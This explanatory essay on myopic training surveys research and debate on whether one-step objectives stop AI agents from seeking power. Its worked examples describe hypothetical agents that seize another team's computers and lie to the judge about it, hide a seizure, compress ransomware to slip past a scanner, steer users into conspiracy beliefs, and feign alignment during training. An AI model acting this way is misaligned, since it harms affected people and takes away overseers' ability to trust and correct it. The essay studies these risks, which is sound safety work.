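Farquhar and colleagues prove that a one-step agent has no incentive to control later states, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to something it maximises. Under ordinary training, an action affects the present state, which affects the next state and so the next reward, which the agent also maximises. A one-step objective excludes later rewards, so every chain from the agent's decision to something it maximises ends at the present step.

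The usual argument for power-seeking depends on the longer chain. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the mere possibility of tampering with its reward later would give an agent a strong goal of self-preservation now, because it must survive and gain control before it can award itself the maximum forever. This goal weakens as the horizon shortens. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step, can prepare a takeover in secret without losing reward, and would receive 1 per step from step 1,000 onward. With γ = 0.9999, the takeover adds 0.45 to the agent's value. With γ = 0.99 it adds 0.00002, and for a one-step agent it adds nothing.

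The diagram assumes that the overseer's score depends only on the present state and action. If she instead waits and scores the action by its results, the diagram gains an arrow from later states to the score. The agent then regains an incentive to control those states, although its objective still covers only one score.

### Three actions and their scores

Suppose an agent runs a data-processing project and can do one of three things today. It can clean today's data, a small task with a long-run value of 0.5. It can build a better pipeline, which has a long-run value of 0.7. Or it can take over another team's computers, which has a long-run value of 0.9. These values correctly forecast the project's recorded reward, which measures output but not the harm to the other team.

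The agent takes whichever action has the highest score, so its choice depends on how the scores arise:

| Source of the scores | Small task | Useful setup | Seizing resources | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge who objects to the seizure | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Setup |
| A judge who forecasts recorded reward correctly | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Seizure |
| Estimates updated on 5 past seizures | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.49 | Setup |
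| Estimates updated on 12 past seizures | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 | Seizure |

In the last two rows, the score starts at the judge's 0.2 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.9 each time a seizure's results come in. After the twelfth seizure's results, the score is 0.702, just above the setup's.

The objecting judge's score is 0.7 below the recorded reward, and her error reduces the project's reward by 0.2. That error also keeps the agent from taking the computers. Her reason for the low score matters a great deal, though. If she counts the harm to the other team, better forecasts won't change her mind. If she only doubts that the seizure would work, a better-informed judge with the same aims would give it 0.9.

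When the scores accurately forecast recorded reward, long-run estimates do bring back instrumental behaviour. The agent takes resources because they are useful later, though that usefulness affects its choice only through the score. Its objective still covers only one step. If the judge discovers the seizure the next day and scores returning the computers at 0.95, the one-step agent returns them. A far-sighted agent that maximised recorded reward would try to keep them, and might have hidden the seizure from her.

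### Retraining on long-run outcomes

Estimates fitted to outcomes are a realistic case, because companies routinely train systems this way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of YouTube's recommender in 2016, which chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Nothing in the choice itself looks past the current recommendation. But the company also retrains the predictor, in a loop:

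1. Deploy a policy that picks the item with the highest predicted long-term metric.
2. Record what users then do.
3. Continue training the predictor on those records, and start again.

Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop is policy iteration, a standard method for finding far-sighted policies. Retraining the predictor estimates the long-run value of each choice under the current policy, and picking the choice with the highest predicted value improves that policy. If the estimates are accurate enough, repeating the loop leads to the policy that a far-sighted reinforcement learner would find. They say some practitioners already knew this, but they were not aware of anyone having published the argument.

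For example, in a three-step version of the seizure, the agent must get an account on the other team's system, raise the account's permissions, and then take the computers. At first it builds the pipeline, except for a few random actions. If one of these leads it into the seizure, it goes back to the pipeline, for a value of about 0.69.

After the first retraining, therefore, getting an account and raising its permissions each score 0.69. Only taking the computers, once the permissions are in place, scores 0.9. The agent now takes the computers whenever it happens to have the permissions, so the second retraining increases the score for raising the permissions to 0.9. The third retraining does the same for getting an account, and the agent then carries out the whole seizure from the start. Every score accurately estimated what had followed that action, and the agent never considered anything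 beyond its current score.

The low-error condition is hard to meet because the records must cover actions that the current policy avoids. If one action in 100 is random and the agent has three options each time, it takes any particular avoided action about once in 300 steps. At first, a complete seizure requires three of these actions in a row, which happens about once in 27 million steps. A recommender with a very large audience collects that much data quickly, but a robot may never collect it. A predictor that generalises well might not need to see a complete seizure if it has seen other ways of acquiring resources pay off.

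Carroll and colleagues add that accurate long-run estimates are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder items for variety. Nobody had studied how much these factors weaken the effect in practice. As a rule of thumb, they suggest treating the longest horizon among a system's metrics as its effective horizon. A recommender retrained on session length would have a horizon of one session, while one retrained on whether users are still subscribed after a year would have a horizon of a year.

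Scores fitted to past behaviour need not favour seizures if the records also mark which behaviour was unwanted. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, one model learned to predict the probability of the intended behaviour and another the probability of blocking the camera, and the agent's score was the first probability minus the second. With exact approval scores, agents showed the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases and never cheated, while ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases. The best agent with learned scores also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

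That absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails to push one box into a hole will seldom manage to cheat, which is harder. The agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training would be needed to see whether the agent regains the ability to push the box in without also cheating.

### Selecting agents by their results

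A long horizon can also return when each score covers only the next step, if a designer compares many agents and keeps the ones that do best over time. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this possibility. It calls an incentive present if some behaviour would raise performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training. Making an agent short-sighted hides its long-run incentives but leaves them present, so a change elsewhere in the training can reveal them.

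Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2, but an agent with γ = 0 should defect every time. Ordinary one-step learners almost always did.

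The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still maximised only its current reward, yet many populations learned to cooperate. A learner that switches to defecting earns 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on, so it soon falls behind the cooperators and the training method replaces it. Cooperation was more common in large populations and with more frequent replacement.

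Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop replaced learners after every step, which a longer time scale cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the cause was a correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it is receiving the benefit now, which makes cooperation look profitable. They separated the two explanations with further experiments. When the outer loop maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was above 1, so a longer time scale can produce cooperation by itself.

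To isolate the correlation, they dropped the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with γ = 0 and occasional random actions. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate in most steps, typically 80–90% of them. If the previous action is equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting earns 0 on average and cooperating earns −1/2. If both cooperation and defection follow the same action more than three-quarters of the time, cooperating has the higher average. The agent then credits its present cooperation with a reward that its earlier cooperation produced.

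This failure occurred only from a contrived start, in which the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and had it begin as if it had just cooperated. Without these, it always learned to defect. Once it had learned to cooperate, though, it kept cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits the next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, with some exceptions. For example, ten learners that faced replacement after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

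The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users whose interests were poorly served used the service less. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. With 20 recommenders and replacement every ten steps, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it changed users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, so apparently only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect of recommendations on users. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, perhaps because the copies of the service diverged and came to need different recommendations.

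These are small systems, and in the prisoner's dilemma each policy had just one adjustable number, which selection can easily tune. A company that compares ten one-step agents each year and keeps the most profitable one gains at most about 3.3 bits per choice, far too little to build an elaborate plan from scratch. This selection could still favour a simple habit, such as always asking for more computers, if the candidates already differ in that respect. Automated selection among thousands of agents every hour would be much more powerful.

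### Influence over the judge

Even if nobody retrains or selects the agent on long-run results, it gains by making its present action look better than it is. Suppose the judge would give seizing the computers 0.2 if she understood it, but 0.8 if the agent described it as borrowing idle machines with the other team's consent. The most flattering description of the pipeline would get 0.75, so the agent seizes the computers and lies about it.

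This incentive favours whichever action the judge can be most wrong about. If a false report about the small task would score 0.95, the agent cleans the data and exaggerates the result. It has no incentive to acquire the computers for their own sake. It also has no reason to influence the judge's later scores. If an hour of flattery scored 0.6 today and raised every later score to 1, a far-sighted agent would flatter the judge despite losing 0.1 today, but a one-step agent would build the pipeline.

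An agent with a short horizon can still have an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues describe clickbait as influence that can be optimal at a horizon of one step, because it gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon takes in that loss, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes slower kinds of influence possible, because it includes the later rewards they bring.

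In another of their examples, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy theory it recommends −100, but that recommendation changes his mind, and he rates each later one 100. Influencing him therefore loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two, and gains 100 over three. A one-step agent that maximises Bob's immediate rating doesn't influence him. If it instead maximises an estimate of his total rating over ten steps, fitted to what earlier users said, the estimated gain is 800, so it shows him the conspiracy theory.

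Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens generally in a simple class of environments where the system can change a person's preferences once and for all. If the changed person's average rating can exceed the best average without the change by a fixed amount, however small, influence is optimal at every sufficiently long horizon. Outside that class, influence can be optimal at some horizons but not at longer ones. In one example, influence yields -10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing yields 1 per step, so influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

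The main reply to worries about the judge is that a one-step agent gains nothing from a harmful plan unless the judge endorses every step. The agent never begins a plan whose first steps she scores below an ordinary alternative, whether the plan is harmful or a good project whose first stages look like a waste of time to her.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent trained to make a profit that discovers it can send ransomware by email. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developers penalize the agent when the scanner raises a warning. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With one-step approval, the agent gains nothing by compressing the code unless the overseer sees some benefit in it. This holds even if she has never thought of compression as a way to hide something.

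The protection is weaker if the judge makes related mistakes. If she had an independent 1/2 chance of wrongly endorsing each of ten steps, she would endorse the whole plan about once in 1,000 times. But she may endorse all ten because of one false belief, for example that the other team has agreed to lend its computers. The chance that she endorses the plan is then the chance that she holds that belief. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that a short-sighted agent may carry out a multi-step trick by accident, when each step scores well for other reasons. They could not prove that a short horizon rules this out, but they consider it much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such tricks.

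### The dispute over myopic training

Researchers debated many of these points in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues name Richard Ngo as a critic of "myopic training", the debate's term for training agents only on their next reward. Ngo thought it would make agents much less capable without clearly making them safer.

One of his arguments turns the one-step equivalence around. If M(s, a) is the score for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, one can define the reward

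R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max_(a′) M(s′, a′).

A far-sighted agent that maximises R, discounted by γ, behaves just like a one-step agent that maximises M. Suppose the choice between the three actions recurs at every step, with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, and γ = 0.99. The formula subtracts 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693 from each score, so the rewards are −0.193, 0.007 and −0.493. Building the pipeline every time earns a discounted total of 0.007 × 100 = 0.7, and the far-sighted agent also prefers this action. Ngo concluded that short-sighted training does not in itself prevent dangerous long-term behaviour.

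Defenders accepted the algebra but argued that nobody would write down the reward R without first having the scores M, and that the conversion makes the agent work out again which actions deserve credit, which the scores already showed. They also argued that people make different mistakes with the two kinds of feedback. A small error in a simple reward, such as a point for every berry collected, can make it optimal to seize all the land where berries grow. Approval is unlikely to have this effect even if it is slightly wrong, because a person who sees the agent seizing land will disapprove.

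Ngo answered that a judge who approves actions because they lead to more berries will also approve of gaining resources. If she would notice and reject a land seizure, she could just as well penalise it in an ordinary reward. This is the same choice as the one between scores of 0.9 and 0.2. His answer is convincing if the judge only forecasts berries, but less so if she can recognise a bad action on sight and could not have listed all the bad actions in advance, as is often the case for people.

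The other main issue was the loss of ability. When an agent sends an email, a trainer who uses ordinary rewards can give a reward of 0 now and wait for the reply to show whether the email was good. An overseer of a one-step agent has to judge the email before it goes out. Ngo thought the overseer would therefore need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. Defenders replied that if the consequences take a hundred years, someone has to predict them anyway, and it is safer for the overseer to do so than an agent whose aims nobody has checked. They also hoped to give the overseer AI assistants, so that together they would remain more capable than the agent.

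The overseer could also watch a whole sequence of actions and then score each one, which Ngo called semi-myopia. This recovers some of the lost ability, but if the sequence gradually misleads her, every action in it will earn a high score, including the first. A version of this problem later appeared in the MONA loan experiment, where approval based on outcomes taught the model to hide nationality again.

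Ngo believed that pure prediction would not avoid the problem either. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To score the opening paragraph, the judge has to predict the rest of the book, and if her prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda in it may influence her. A vague prediction would protect her, but then she couldn't reward plans that depend on details, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it.

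This argument is probably too strong, since a judge can often see that a plan needs good bolts without predicting which ones, and can score the choice of bolts when it comes up. She would mainly lose plans whose early steps make sense only given exact later details.

Both sides largely agreed that a one-step objective in training does not guarantee a model that thinks only one step ahead. To predict a long-run score, a model has to reason about the distant future, and it may acquire goals about that future. Carlsmith has a similar concern about short episodes that aim to produce long-term planning. He expects them, like long episodes, to make a model more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. Such a model might follow the judge's scores during training and pursue its own goals once it could do so safely. The proof about one-step incentives does not rule this out, because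 it concerns what training rewards, not which goals the model acquires.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* credits Evan Hubinger and colleagues with the idea that short-sighted training could partly guard against models that only pretend to share their trainers' goals. One proposal was to reward a model for matching the overseer's own answer, rather than have anyone rate the model's answer, so that it gains nothing by persuading her. Critics objected that copying a far-sighted overseer may require her long-term reasoning and her goals. The reply was that a true imitator would copy even her odd habits and mistakes, while an agent pursuing her goals would drop them wherever they got in the way. One could in principle test for that difference, but only where her mistakes are known and the model does not gain by hiding its goals.
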